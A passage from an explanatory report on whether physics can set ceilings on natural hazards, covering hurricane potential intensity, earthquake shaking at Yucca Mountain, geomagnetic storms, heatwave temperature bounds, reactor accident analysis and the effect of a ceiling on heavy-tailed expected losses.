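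The sea supplies heat in proportion to $C_k V (k^* - k)$, and friction consumes wind energy in proportion to $C_D V^3$. Friction turns that energy back into heat, which the engine can use again. At best, the engine converts a fraction $(T_s - T_o)/T_s$ of its heat into motion, the limit that Carnot found for any heat engine. In a steady storm, the energy produced equals the energy lost:

$$\frac{T_s - T_o}{T_s}\left[C_k V (k^* - k) + C_D V^3\right] = C_D V^3$$

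Collecting the friction terms on one side and dividing by V gives the potential intensity:

$$V^2 = \frac{C_k}{C_D}\cdot\frac{T_s - T_o}{T_o}\cdot(k^* - k)$$

Take a tropical sea at 30°C, or 303 kelvin, with the outflow at 200 kelvin. Saturated air at 30°C holds 27.5 grams of vapor per kilogram. If the air above the sea is equally warm but only 80 percent saturated, it holds 22 grams. The difference of 5.5 grams, at 2.5 million joules per kilogram of vapor, makes k* − k equal to 13,750 joules per kilogram. With $C_k/C_D$ = 1,

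$$V^2 = 1 \times \frac{103}{200} \times 13{,}750 \approx 7{,}080$$

so V is about 84 meters per second, or 188 mph. At half that speed, the engine would produce about three times as much energy as friction consumed, and the storm could strengthen. At twice that speed, it would produce only half as much as friction consumed, and the storm would have to weaken.

The answer is quite sensitive to the inputs, as changing one at a time shows.

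| Change to the example | Maximum wind |
|---|---|
| None | 84 m/s (188 mph) |
| Outflow at 210 kelvin instead of 200 | 78 m/s (175 mph) |
| Air 85 percent saturated instead of 80 | 73 m/s (163 mph) |
| No reuse of frictional heat | 68 m/s (153 mph) |
| $C_k/C_D$ = 0.6 instead of 1 | 65 m/s (146 mph) |

Tziperman (2021) gets only 47 meters per second from a similar calculation in *Hurricanes*, a set of Harvard course notes. The calculation assumes less vapor and moister air, and leaves out frictional heat. A wind speed of 47 meters per second is only Category 2 on the five-category scale that American forecasters use, so a rough calculation of this kind is more useful for explaining where a limit comes from than for estimating how high it is.

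### Doubtful assumptions

The ratio $C_k/C_D$ is hard to measure, because in extreme wind the sea surface breaks up into waves, foam and spray. Emanuel (2000), in *A Statistical Analysis of Tropical Cyclone Intensity*, warned that real limits might differ considerably from calculated ones for this reason. Rousseau-Rizzi and Emanuel (2019), in *An Evaluation of Hurricane Superintensity in Axisymmetric Numerical Models*, give 0.0012 as the value of $C_k$ generally thought most representative of intense hurricanes, and use 0.002 for $C_D$. Those values give the ratio of 0.6 in the table. (In their own simulations they set the ratio to 1, partly because they wanted very strong storms.)

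The theory also assumes a steady storm, but real storms seldom stay at their peak intensity. In Emanuel's data, they typically strengthened to a sharp maximum and began to weaken soon afterwards, even over warm water. The upper limit mostly still holds, because a storm that has too little time to reach it stays below it. However, when a storm moves quickly from warm water to cold, its winds can exceed the potential intensity of its new location because they take time to adjust (Wing, Sobel and Camargo, 2007).

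That matters a good deal in the northeastern United States. Masters (2026), in *How strong can a hurricane get in a warming world?*, gives Boston a potential intensity of only 78 mph, based on Emanuel's figures with an allowance for recent warming. A hurricane moving quickly from the south could arrive with stronger winds, so an engineer in Boston would be seriously mistaken to take 78 mph as the maximum.

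Frictional heat, which raises the limit by 23 percent in the example, is more controversial. Critics led by Anastassia Makarieva argued that it does not increase potential intensity. Rousseau-Rizzi and Emanuel (2020) replied that frictional heat warms the air near the surface and so reduces the flow of heat from the sea, which can weaken the effect but not eliminate it. This fits fairly well with a simulation by Zhang and Altshuler (1999), in which frictional heating increased the strongest surface wind by about 10 percent.

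Emanuel's original derivation also assumes gradient-wind balance, in which the inward pull of low pressure exactly offsets the outward effects of the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation. Near the surface, friction slows the air and lets it rush inward. It can overshoot and circle faster than the balanced speed until it is thrown outward again. Observers have found winds up to 10 meters per second above the balanced speed in some storms. Makarieva and Nefiodov (2022), in *A critical analysis of the assumptions underlying the formulation of maximum potential intensity*, argue that the derivation's assumptions conflict with each other. At the height of the strongest circling wind, one part of the theory requires the air to get warmer towards the center and another requires it to get cooler. They conclude that the air there must be moving faster than the balanced speed.

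### Simulated storms above the limit

The problem with gradient-wind balance showed up in computer models. In 2001 Hausman noticed that simulated hurricanes became unrealistically strong as the model's grid became finer. In 2003 Persing and Montgomery found that the winds in such simulations could far exceed potential intensity, which they called "superintensity". They suspected that very warm, moist air from the eye was leaking into the eyewall and supplying extra energy.

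Bryan and Rotunno showed in 2009 that most of the excess came from air overshooting the balanced speed, not from this leak. In one set of experiments, they changed only the horizontal mixing length, a setting that controls how strongly turbulence blends neighboring air. As they cut it from about 3,000 meters to 125, the strongest wind rose from below the theoretical limit to 150 percent of it. When they added a term for the overshoot to the formula, the new limit held well.

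The new term depends on the rotation and updraft at the point of strongest wind, so nobody can calculate it before the storm exists. Rousseau-Rizzi and Emanuel tried to avoid both this difficulty and the assumption of balance. They imagined two neighboring loops of air, one rising just inside the ring of strongest wind and the other just outside it. Subtracting one loop's energy budget from the other's leaves only the budget of the eyewall. This gives the formula used in the example as a limit on the surface wind, without assuming gradient-wind balance or a perfect heat engine far from the center.

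In tests with two models, surface winds exceeded the thermodynamic limit by no more than about 7 percent as the mixing length was halved step by step from 2,000 meters to about 63 meters.

The experiments support the energy budget well, but they are weaker support for a ceiling that could be stated in advance. Every storm started in the same environment, yet peak winds more than doubled across the experiments, and the calculated limit rose with them. The limit could rise because Rousseau-Rizzi and Emanuel took the enthalpy and outflow temperature from inside each simulated storm. In their 2020 reply, they acknowledged that the theory is not closed, since it does not determine either quantity. A forecaster has to estimate both from the surrounding atmosphere.

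Real storms don't seem to reach the extreme winds of the low-mixing simulations. These simulations treat a hurricane as perfectly symmetrical, so they leave out much of the turbulence that limits wind speeds in real ones. The simple limit may therefore hold in nature partly because the theory leaves out two effects that offset each other, the overshoot, which strengthens the wind, and the mixing, which weakens it.

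### How close real storms come

In 2000, Emanuel compared observed storms with the theory by dividing each storm's strongest wind by the potential intensity at that place and time of year. He selected 56 Atlantic storms since 1958 and 73 western North Pacific storms since 1970, none of which had been cut short by land or cold water.

Among storms of hurricane strength, peak wind speeds were spread about evenly up to the potential intensity, and almost no storms exceeded it. If the potential intensity is 80 meters per second, a hurricane is about as likely to peak between 70 and 75 as between 40 and 45.

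These hurricane data provide evidence of a finite maximum, which rain gauge records have not. The curves Emanuel fitted correspond to shape parameters of about −0.83 in the Atlantic and −1.01 in the Pacific, close to the −1 of a flat distribution that stops abruptly. The sample is small, but a heavy-tailed distribution would have a positive shape parameter.

The data support the existence of a limit better than they support its calculated value. Emanuel had already reduced the theoretical winds by 20 percent to allow for slower wind near the surface. The fitted lines still ended at about 90 percent of the reduced value, or about 72 percent of the original calculation. He suggested that the value used for the ratio $C_k/C_D$ might be too high, or the 20 percent reduction too small.

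Most storms fall short for reasons that the formula omits. Winds that change with height, known as wind shear, tilt and disrupt a storm. A hurricane also stirs up cold water from below, which cuts off part of its own heat supply, and its eyewall may break down and re-form farther out. Emanuel has put the share of all storms that reach the limit at perhaps one or two percent, according to *Are we reaching the point where hurricanes can no longer strengthen further?*

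### Haiyan, Patricia and Melissa

Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines in 2013 with winds above 192 mph. In *How strong can a hurricane get?*, Judt (2017) calculates a potential intensity of about 200 mph for typical conditions in the tropical western Pacific, so Haiyan came very close to that limit. The exact gap is uncertain because regular research flights into western Pacific typhoons had ended in 1987, and forecasters had to estimate Haiyan's winds mainly from satellite images.

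Hurricane Patricia reached 215 mph off the Pacific coast of Mexico in 2015, the highest sustained wind on record for any tropical cyclone. Judt counts Patricia as slightly above its theoretical maximum, along with Hurricane Irma, which reached 185 mph in 2017 where typical Atlantic conditions allowed 180. Patricia exceeded the limit for typical water, but perhaps not the limit for the water it crossed, which was at a record 30.5 to 31°C. For the most favorable tenth of September conditions, Emanuel's maps show a maximum of 224 mph or more near Mexico.

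Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica on October 28, 2025, is the best recent test of a thermodynamic limit. The National Hurricane Center's final report raised the storm's estimated peak wind to 190 mph, which ties the Atlantic record, according to The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026). Masters gives two estimates of its potential intensity, one from the SHIPS forecasting model and one from the University of Wisconsin. ClickOnDetroit's *Hurricane Melissa nears max potential intensity that earth can produce* (2025) gave a lower estimate as the storm approached land.

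| Estimate | Potential intensity | Melissa's peak as a share |
|---|---|---|
| ClickOnDetroit | 184 mph | 103% |
| SHIPS | 197 mph | 96% |
| University of Wisconsin | 200 mph | 95% |

A limit of 184 mph is possible as a local estimate, but it cannot be the limit for the Earth's atmosphere as a whole, as ClickOnDetroit described it, because Patricia had been much stronger ten years before. Freedman's *Why Hurricane Melissa turned into a supercharged monster* reports that Emanuel told CNN that Melissa had reached its potential intensity. Hurricane records give wind speeds in steps of 5 knots, or about 6 mph, so a gap of 7 mph is barely more than one step. Melissa was at or near the limit, but the data are too coarse to show whether it was above or below.

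An instrument dropped from an aircraft also measured a gust of 252 mph in Melissa. This does not contradict the theory, because potential intensity refers to sustained wind, which American forecasters average over a minute, and a gust lasts only seconds.

Melissa reached this intensity despite light to moderate wind shear, slow movement that brought up cooler water, and contact with Jamaica's mountains. Masters estimates that without these factors, and over the warmer water of mid-September, it might have reached 215 mph.

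### The limit is rising

How much warmer water raises potential intensity depends on how the air above it changes, because the formula uses the contrast between sea and air. If the sea in the example warms by one degree, the maximum wind rises by 3 to 4 percent when the air stays 80 percent saturated, but by about 15 percent when the amount of moisture in the air stays the same. Masters cites a 2023 paper in which the increase is 5 to 7 percent per degree of sea temperature.

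Between 1982 and 2017, potential intensity in the northern tropics rose by about 8.6 mph in the peak months of the season. In climate models, sulfate pollution, which reflects sunlight, offset nearly all of the effect of greenhouse gases on potential intensity between 1850 and 2005. Since about 1980, clean-air laws have removed much of that pollution, and potential intensity has risen.

Imperial College London's *Climate Change Impact Attribution of Hurricane Melissa* estimates that potential intensity in the Caribbean in October has increased by 5 to 6 meters per second since pre-industrial times. In its storm model, the frequency of a landfall in Jamaica as strong as Melissa's has risen from once in 8,100 years to once in 1,700 years. Those return periods are far longer than the record and depend on the model, but the direction of change is well supported. World Weather Attribution's *Climate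 change enhanced intensity of Hurricane Melissa, testing limits of adaptation* (2025) finds that warming made potential intensity as high as that of October 2025 about six times more likely. It also attributes about 43 percent of the variability in Caribbean potential intensity to natural cycles in the Atlantic.

A higher limit affects ordinary hurricanes too. Because storms' wind speeds are spread evenly below the limit, Emanuel reasoned that a 10 percent rise in potential intensity should raise the winds of real hurricanes by about 10 percent on average. The rise need not change how many hurricanes form.

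In *The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir–Simpson hurricane wind scale*, Wehner and Kossin (2024) used potential intensity to assess whether the American hurricane scale still makes sense. Category 5 begins at 70 meters per second (157 mph) and has no upper limit. They considered a hypothetical Category 6 for winds above 86 meters per second (192 mph). Of 197 Category 5 storms between 1980 and 2021, five would qualify, including Haiyan and Patricia, and all five occurred in the last nine years of that period. Melissa would fall just short of Category 6.

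Five storms are too few to establish a trend, especially because measurement methods have changed. Potential intensity gives stronger evidence because meteorologists can calculate it every day, whether or not there is a storm. Wehner and Kossin found that potential intensity was 2.6 times as likely to exceed the Category 6 threshold in the second half of 1979–2019 as in the first. With two degrees of warming above pre-industrial levels, they project that the risk would rise by about 50 percent near the Philippines and double in the Gulf of Mexico.

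Global climate models show the risk of a Category 6 storm rising with warming, but their estimates differ widely. One gives a 7 percent annual chance of such a storm somewhere in the world at about two degrees of warming. Another gives 25 percent in the present climate, which is more than observed, and four times as much at two degrees. Wehner and Kossin caution against taking these results too literally. They wanted to draw attention to the growing risk from wind and do not propose changing the official scale.

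### Firmer than PMP, but only for wind

The limit on hurricane wind speed is firmer than PMP because potential intensity theory explains why the wind stops increasing, although the published values are not much more precise than PMP estimates. The theory calculates the storm's motion from the supply of energy and the loss to friction. PMP analysts have to take the strongest ascent from past storms, and nobody has found a comparable process that limits rainfall.

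Potential intensity is also much easier to test than PMP, because every hurricane over open water provides a comparison, while a dam may stand for a century without a storm close to PMP. If observers regularly measured sustained winds 50 percent above the calculated limit, they would have good reason to doubt the theory.

Researchers can apply the theory where no storms have been recorded. Nobody has observed a tropical cyclone in the Persian Gulf, but Lin and Emanuel calculated in 2015 that water at 35°C there could support winds of 296 mph. The worst storm in their simulations, with a return period of about 30,000 years, reached 257 mph. The 296 mph limit alone would be of little use to a builder in Dubai, because the formula omits the dry air and wind shear that usually keep storms out of the Gulf.

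The formula also omits the storm's width, forward speed and lifetime. Irma stayed at Category 5 for more than 60 hours, and the theory sets no limit on how long a storm could stay that strong. A slow-moving storm tends to have weaker wind because it cools the sea beneath it, but it drops more rain on one place, as Harvey did. The hurricane with the strongest wind may therefore not be the one that brings the most rain.

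Storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore, depends on the storm's wind, size and track, and on the shape of the coast. The worst storm Lin and Emanuel simulated raised the sea by 7.5 meters at Dubai. They could get this figure only by modeling the storm and the water together.

Damage is even harder to bound. According to a NOAA rule of thumb reported by Masters, a 215 mph hurricane has about four times the damage potential of a 180 mph one. If damage rises that steeply, raising the estimate of maximum wind by 10 percent doubles the estimate of maximum damage. Damage must eventually stop rising, because a storm cannot destroy more than people have built. Imperial College London's model treats the destruction in the area Melissa hit as already nearly complete. Even so, one version of the analysis attributes 12 percent of the damage to climate change, an increase of about 14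 percent over the damage expected without it. Imperial elsewhere gives 34 percent for the same 7 percent increase in wind.

Hurricane Melissa cost Jamaica $8.8 billion, or 41 percent of its annual economic output, and killed 95 people across the region. At least 31 of them died in Haiti, where the hurricane never made landfall but floods hit a population already in a humanitarian crisis. In the United States, wind directly causes only 8 percent of deaths from tropical cyclones, according to figures that Wehner and Kossin cite. Storm surge causes 49 percent and flooding from rain causes 27 percent.

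## Which other hazards have a ceiling that physics can defend?

A hurricane's potential intensity works as a ceiling because friction eventually uses up all the energy the storm can draw from the sea. Other proposed ceilings depend on how much stress rock can carry, how much pressure the Earth's magnetic field can hold, or how hot air can get before it rises. For nuclear reactors, the ceiling came instead from engineers' judgment about which failures were credible.

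### Earthquake shaking at Yucca Mountain

Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas, is the designated site of an underground repository for the most radioactive American nuclear waste. Several dozen specialists completed a probabilistic analysis of its earthquake hazard in 1998. Analysts later extended the results to an annual exceedance probability of 1 in 100 million, or 1 in 10,000 over a 10,000-year repository lifetime. *Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2013) gives the results as multiples of gravity (g) and as the ground's peak speed.

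| Annual exceedance probability | Peak acceleration | Peak velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 3 g | 3 m/s |
| 1 in 10 million | 6 g | 6.5 m/s |
| 1 in 100 million | 11 g | 13 m/s |

The highest ground velocity in more than 100,000 earthquake recordings was 3.2 m/s, in Taiwan in 1999. Most qualified seismologists thought the upper values in the table were physically impossible.

These estimates of extreme shaking came from the upper tail of a log-normal distribution, which has no maximum. The main faults near the site produce a large earthquake every 50,000 to 100,000 years, so an annual probability of 1 in 100 million corresponds to shaking that only about 1 in 1,000 such earthquakes would cause. Many analysts cut such distributions off at two or three standard deviations, but Hanks and colleagues found no basis for this, because recorded ground velocities follow the distribution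 to at least three.

A defensible cutoff for ground motion has to come from the physics of the rock. Real rock yields or breaks under strong enough waves, whereas the usual theory of earthquake waves treats it as perfectly elastic and able to carry waves of any size. Andrews's *Deterministic Modeling of Physically-Limited Ground Motion* applied two limits: a fault can release only the stress stored on it, and the waves cannot exceed the strength of the material they pass through.

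Andrews, Hanks and Whitney (2007), in *Physical limits on ground motion at Yucca Mountain*, simulated a nearly worst-case earthquake on the Solitario Canyon Fault, about a kilometer from the site. The fault releases almost all of its stress and ruptures at a speed that makes waves from every part of it reinforce each other at the repository. The two sides slip 15 meters at the surface, more than twice the largest slip known for this type of fault. The ground at the repository reaches a horizontal velocity of 4.3 m/s if the rock stays elastic and 3.6 m/s if it yields.

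More extreme assumptions about friction would raise the elastic velocities by a third, to about 5.8 m/s, so these values are not quite a strict maximum. That is still less than half of the 13 m/s in the hazard analysis. Duan and Day (2010), in *Sensitivity Study of Physical Limits on Ground Motion at Yucca Mountain*, also found that the results depend on the fault's shape at depth and the strength of the shallow rock. But the original simulation was two-dimensional, and three-dimensional versions of a simplified test case gave velocities only about 0.6 times as high. Other research groups reproduced simplified versions with their own programs.

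### Rock that never broke

The mountain's rock provides a check on the hazard curve. Most of the waste tunnels would run through volcanic rock 12.8 million years old, weakened by cavities that gas bubbles left as it cooled. Strong shaking would have cracked the rock between the cavities, but geologists who mapped the exploratory tunnels found no such damage. Engineers crushed samples 29 cm wide to find the breaking strain, then calculated that producing it would take shaking of 1.0 to 2.3 m/s if the rock is relatively weak and 1.7 to 4.8 m/s if it is strong.

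Nuclear tests have shaken similar cliffs more violently. In 1968, an underground explosion called Boxcar and other tests nearby shattered a bluff about 1.5 km from Boxcar's crater, bringing down boulders 5 meters across. Close to such explosions, the ground moves at 5 to 10 m/s. Yucca Mountain's western face, by contrast, has only scattered boulders at its foot. Isotopes that cosmic rays create in exposed rock show that boulders can lie there for hundreds of thousands of years, so a great rockfall would still be visible. Hanks and colleagues conclude that no such shaking has occurred there for at least 250,000 years.

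Precariously balanced rocks on the same face would topple in much weaker shaking. Hanks and colleagues calculated that the 1998 probabilities would have to fall by a factor of 2.7 to 18 to give the undamaged volcanic rock even a 5 percent chance of surviving, and by a factor of about 5 to 39 for five balanced rocks. The balanced rocks are weaker evidence because their ages are uncertain. If they became precarious only 15,000 years ago, the lowest estimate, they no longer conflict clearly with the 1998 curve.

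Hanks and colleagues distinguish shaking that cannot occur from shaking that has not occurred. The undamaged rock shows that the 1998 curve was too high at moderate velocities. It cannot rule out 13 m/s, because an event with an annual probability of 1 in 100 million has only about a 12 percent chance of happening in 12.8 million years. Ruling out that velocity requires the calculation based on rock strength.

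The repository's contractor, Bechtel SAIC, nevertheless used the undamaged rock to set the bound. It expressed the ground velocity that would have visibly damaged the rock as eight probability distributions, combined each with the original hazard curve and averaged the results. A velocity with a 25 percent chance of lying below the bound would keep at most about 25 percent of its original annual probability. This method reduces the probabilities gradually and allows for uncertainty about the rock, but it treats damaging shaking as impossible because it hasn't happened in a long time. The lack of damage is still impressive, because the land around the mountain was stretching more than 100 times faster when the rock was young, presumably with more earthquakes.

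An earthquake catalog could not have provided this evidence, since even Japan's long record barely constrains the maximum magnitude. But the geological evidence applies only to Yucca Mountain. Another site would need its own fault model and strength tests, and might have no fragile rocks.

### The largest magnetic storm

The Sun sometimes throws out huge clouds of magnetized gas. When one reaches the Earth, charged particles trapped in its magnetic field carry a current that weakens the field at the equator. Physicists measure the strength of the resulting geomagnetic storm by this drop, called the Dst index, in nanoteslas (nT). The undisturbed field at the equator is about 30,000 nT.

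In 2011 Vasyliūnas estimated that the largest imaginable geomagnetic storm would have a Dst of about −2,500 nT. He assumed that the total pressure at any point, from trapped gas and from the disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field, cannot greatly exceed the gas pressure that the field can hold there. That limit is proportional to the square of the field's strength. The field weakens with the cube of the distance from the Earth's center, so at twice the distance it can hold only 1/64 of the pressure.

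The solar wind would also have to supply enough energy. Vasyliūnas (2013), in *Time scale of the largest imaginable magnetic storm*, calculated that this would take about 2 to 6 hours under conditions typical of the greatest observed storms. A brief burst would not be enough, but a solar cloud can take longer than that to pass the Earth.

The March 1989 storm, which blacked out Quebec, reached about −590 nT, or 24 percent of the proposed maximum. The largest storm on record came in September 1859. Tsurutani, Lakhina and colleagues (2013), in *Extreme Space Weather Events*, put it at −1,760 nT, or 70 percent of the maximum.

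Neither storm is a close test of the limit, and the 1859 value is a reconstruction. The pressure assumption holds only "in order of magnitude", so a storm of −3,500 nT would not refute the theory. The argument provides a sound reason to expect a ceiling and a rough estimate of its height, but −2,500 nT is too uncertain to use as an exact design value.

The pressure limit of −2,500 nT also applies to only one effect of a storm, the drop in the magnetic field that Dst measures. *An extreme coronal mass ejection and consequences for the magnetosphere and Earth* describes a "perfect" solar eruption that could produce a storm at that limit. Its shock wave would reach the Earth within about 12 hours and change the magnetic field in near-Earth space by about 30 nT per second. Unwanted currents in long transmission lines depend on how fast the field changes, so a grid operator who designed for −2,500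 nT could still face faster changes than expected.

### The hottest possible day

Zhang and Boos (2023), in *An upper bound for extreme temperatures over midlatitude land*, proposed that heatwaves end when air near the ground becomes buoyant enough to rise deep into the atmosphere. The rising air forms clouds and rain, which cool the surface. The maximum surface temperature therefore depends on the temperature several kilometers up, where the pressure is 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. The warmer the air is at that level, the hotter the air near the ground can get before it rises.

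The calculation uses moist static energy, which combines the heat in a kilogram of air, the heat its vapor would release on condensing and the energy due to its height. Rising air keeps this total almost constant. Air at the ground becomes unstable once its total exceeds that of saturated air at 500 hPa, so the surface temperature $T_s$ can be at most

$$T_s \le T_{500} + \frac{L_v}{c_p}(q^*_{500} - q_s) + \frac{g}{c_p}(z_{500} - z_s)$$

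Here $T_{500}$ is the temperature at 500 hPa, $q^*_{500}$ is the vapor that saturated air there would hold, and $q_s$ is the vapor near the ground. The heights of the two levels are $z_{500}$ and $z_s$. The heat released by condensing a kilogram of vapor is $L_v$, the heat needed to warm a kilogram of air by one degree is $c_p$, and the acceleration of gravity is $g$.

In the Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021, the temperature at 500 hPa was about −5°C. For a sea-level site, the height term adds 57.5 degrees to that temperature and the saturated vapor adds 13.1, so the limit is about 66°C if the air at the ground is perfectly dry. Each gram of vapor per kilogram of air at the ground lowers the limit by 2.5 degrees, so with 8 grams it is about 46°C.

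Zhang and Boos compared the dry-air limit with summer temperatures over land between 40 and 65 degrees north and found that very few exceeded it. On the hottest day of the year, the energy of surface air had typically just reached the level needed for convection, and rain peaked the next day as temperatures fell. The 2021 record had zero probability under many fitted curves, but the theory explains most of its margin over the previous record. The air at 500 hPa was 2.2 degrees warmer than on the day of the previous record, which raised the limit by 4.5 degrees, and the surface temperature broke the record by 5 degrees.

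The limit for very dry air is in dispute. Nicolas and Hotz (2026) point out in *Dry and moist convective upper bounds for near-surface temperatures* that dry air can become buoyant and rise without forming cloud. Once the surface air holds less vapor than saturated air at 500 hPa, further drying should no longer raise the limit. The two versions of the limit give these results for the same example.

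| Vapor near the ground | Zhang and Boos | Nicolas and Hotz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 g/kg | 66°C | 52°C |
| 4 g/kg | 56°C | 52°C |
| 8 g/kg | 46°C | 46°C |
| 12 g/kg | 36°C | 36°C |

In *A Clarification of the Derivation in Zhang and Boos (2023)*, Zhang replied that the dry-air limit describes a column of air heated from the ground to the top of the weather-producing layer, a case that "may not be realistic" but is physically consistent.

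Nicolas and Hotz have the better argument about when air at the ground first becomes buoyant at 500 hPa, but temperatures measured by weather balloons exceed their limit too, by up to about 5 degrees. This happens mostly over deserts and high plateaus, where the heated layer can reach above 500 hPa, so heat from the ground helps set the 500 hPa temperature that is supposed to limit the surface temperature. A thin layer of even hotter air near the surface adds several degrees more. Some past heatwaves in moister places have also exceeded the limit locally by more than 5 degrees, although the limit fits the average hottest day well.

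Humid heat is harder to bound. Li and Tamarin-Brodsky (2025), in *Atmospheric stability sets maximum moist heat and convection in the midlatitudes*, found that the yearly maximum of combined heat and humidity exceeded the 500 hPa limit, on average, at more than 96 percent of the midlatitude land locations they examined. A warm layer a kilometer or two up can act as a lid, so heat and moisture build up beneath it long after the air above has become unstable. Li and Tamarin-Brodsky propose using the strength of the lid as the limit instead. This limit matches observations much better, but calculating it requires details of the atmosphere that vary from one heatwave to the next.

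Convection therefore limits how hot many heatwaves can get, but the theory doesn't give a single maximum temperature. A forecaster can calculate the limit for a given day, but someone designing a power station would also need the highest possible temperature at 500 hPa, which is an input to the theory. The limit is also rising, and Zhang and Boos estimate that it rises about twice as fast as the global average temperature.

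### The maximum credible accident

American regulators once judged reactor designs and sites against a "maximum credible accident", the worst accident they considered believable. For water-cooled reactors, this was usually a sudden break in a large coolant pipe. Regulators generally assumed that the containment building would hold, and considered a burst reactor vessel not credible.

A large pipe break in a reactor counted as the maximum accident only because regulators had excluded worse ones. Its effects have physical limits, since a reactor contains a known amount of fuel and coolant, but nothing in physics prevents a vessel from bursting or two safety systems from failing together. Engineers could make such failures very unlikely, but calling them "incredible" did not give a probability that anyone could check.

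The British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer objected in 1967 that basing regulation on selected accidents was arbitrary, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. He proposed analyzing a whole range of accidents, each with a probability and consequences. A limit curve would then allow a large release of radioactivity only if its probability was low enough.

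To do this for a real reactor, analysts had to estimate the chances of thousands of component failures. Norman Rasmussen of MIT proposed using fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. For example, if a pump and its backup each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire that destroys both pumps, the chance of losing both rises to about 11 in 10,000, and the fire accounts for nearly all of it. Stephen Hanauer, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, supported the project but asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

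In 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study*, the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power. Critics attacked it so fiercely that the NRC disavowed its executive summary. The NRC's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study*, credits the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island with rescuing the work. In that accident, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown without any large pipe break.

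Probabilistic analysis still relies on judgment. An analyst who leaves a chain of failures out of a fault tree in effect gives it a probability of zero, which amounts to calling it incredible. The advantage is that a critic can add the missing chain and see how much the total changes. The NRC now combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgment.

### When a ceiling holds

These cases suggest four conditions for trusting a ceiling. First, a physical limit, such as the supply of energy or the strength of a material, has to cap the hazard. Second, the calculation should depend on few untested assumptions. Third, independent physical evidence should support it. Fourth, human actions should not be able to raise the limit.

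| Ceiling | What sets the limit | Weakest assumption | Outside evidence | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaking at Yucca Mountain | Rock strength and stored stress | Fault shape and shallow rock strength | Undamaged rock, boulders, balanced rocks | Nothing people are likely to do |
| Magnetic storm | Pressure the Earth's field can hold | Exact pressure limit | No storm near the limit | Nothing people can do |
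| Midlatitude heat | Onset of convection | Conditions in the air above | Thousands of hot days, with exceptions | Greenhouse warming |
| Reactor accident | Judgment about credible failures | Completeness of the list | Operating experience and accidents | Design changes, operators, saboteurs |

The ceiling at Yucca Mountain is the strongest of the four because simulated earthquakes, the ages of boulders and the uncracked rock in the tunnels all support it, and an error in the simulations would not affect the other evidence. The maximum credible accident is the weakest because an operator who disables a safety system can make an excluded accident possible, and a saboteur can choose the combination of failures that the designer thought too unlikely to consider.

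PMP fails the first two conditions. A storm need not run out of water, because winds keep bringing in vapor. The method also depends on the untested assumption that at least one cataloged storm was as efficient as physically possible.

Little independent evidence supports PMP estimates, and the storms that have exceeded published values count against them. Old river terraces that no flood has covered can play the same role as balanced rocks, showing that a river has stayed below a certain level for thousands of years. They cannot show that a larger flood is impossible, and they record river flow rather than rainfall depth.

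PMP comes closest to meeting the last condition. Warming can raise the limit on rainfall, but no one can choose to send a larger storm over a particular dam. The probable maximum flood depends more on human decisions, because people pave land upstream, build other dams that can fail, and decide how full to keep the reservoir.

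## If a ceiling is known but very high, how much does it reduce the expected loss?

No disaster can kill more people than are alive. We can be sure of this ceiling without a theory of storms or rock strength, and it guarantees that the expected loss (the probability-weighted average of all possible losses) is finite. Whether the expected loss is also small depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger.

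### Cutting off a heavy tail

The Pareto distribution is the standard example of a heavy tail. If the smallest loss is 1, the chance that a loss exceeds x is $x^{-\alpha}$. The tail exponent α is 1/ξ, where ξ is the shape parameter used for rainfall and lifespans. A smaller α means a heavier tail. A loss ten times larger is 100 times rarer when α = 2, but only about six times rarer when α = 0.8.

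Now suppose that no loss can exceed H. The distribution loses the part of its tail above H, which had probability $H^{-\alpha}$, and dividing the rest by $1 - H^{-\alpha}$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. The mean is then

$$\int_1^H x \cdot \frac{\alpha x^{-\alpha-1}}{1-H^{-\alpha}}\,dx = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{H^{1-\alpha}-1}{1-H^{-\alpha}}$$

for any α other than 1.

| Tail exponent α | H = 1,000 | H = 1 million | H = 8 billion | No ceiling |
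|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 59 | 380 | infinite |
| 0.6 | 23 | 375 | 13,700 | infinite |

The ceiling hardly affects the mean loss when α = 2, because losses near it are so rare, but it largely determines the mean when α is below 1. In that case, the mean grows roughly as $H^{1-\alpha}$ for a large ceiling H, so overestimating the ceiling tenfold raises the mean by nearly 60 percent at α = 0.8 and by a factor of 2.5 at α = 0.6.

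A low ceiling therefore reduces the expected loss a great deal, while a ceiling of 8 billion does little beyond making the mean finite. At α = 0.8, lowering H from 8 billion to 1,000 divides the mean by about 30, although only 1 loss in 250 exceeded 1,000 under the higher ceiling.

The average of past losses is a poor estimate of such a mean. With α = 0.8 and H = 8 billion, half of all losses are below 2.4. Losses above 800 million occur about once in 16 million events, yet they contribute 37 percent of the mean. A record of 1,000 events would almost certainly contain none of them, and its average would usually be far below the true mean of 380.

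### Wars and epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They scaled each death toll to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion, so the 73 million deaths of the Second World War count as about 228 million. An ordinary tail fit gave a shape parameter above 1, which implies an infinite mean. That is impossible, because a war cannot kill more people than are alive. The data did not reveal this limit because no conflict had come near it, and even the worst, China's Three Kingdoms wars, killed about 19 percent of the people then alive.

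Their solution was to stretch the scale so that the limit moves off to infinity. They replaced each toll Y with

$$Z = L - H \ln\left(\frac{H-Y}{H-L}\right)$$

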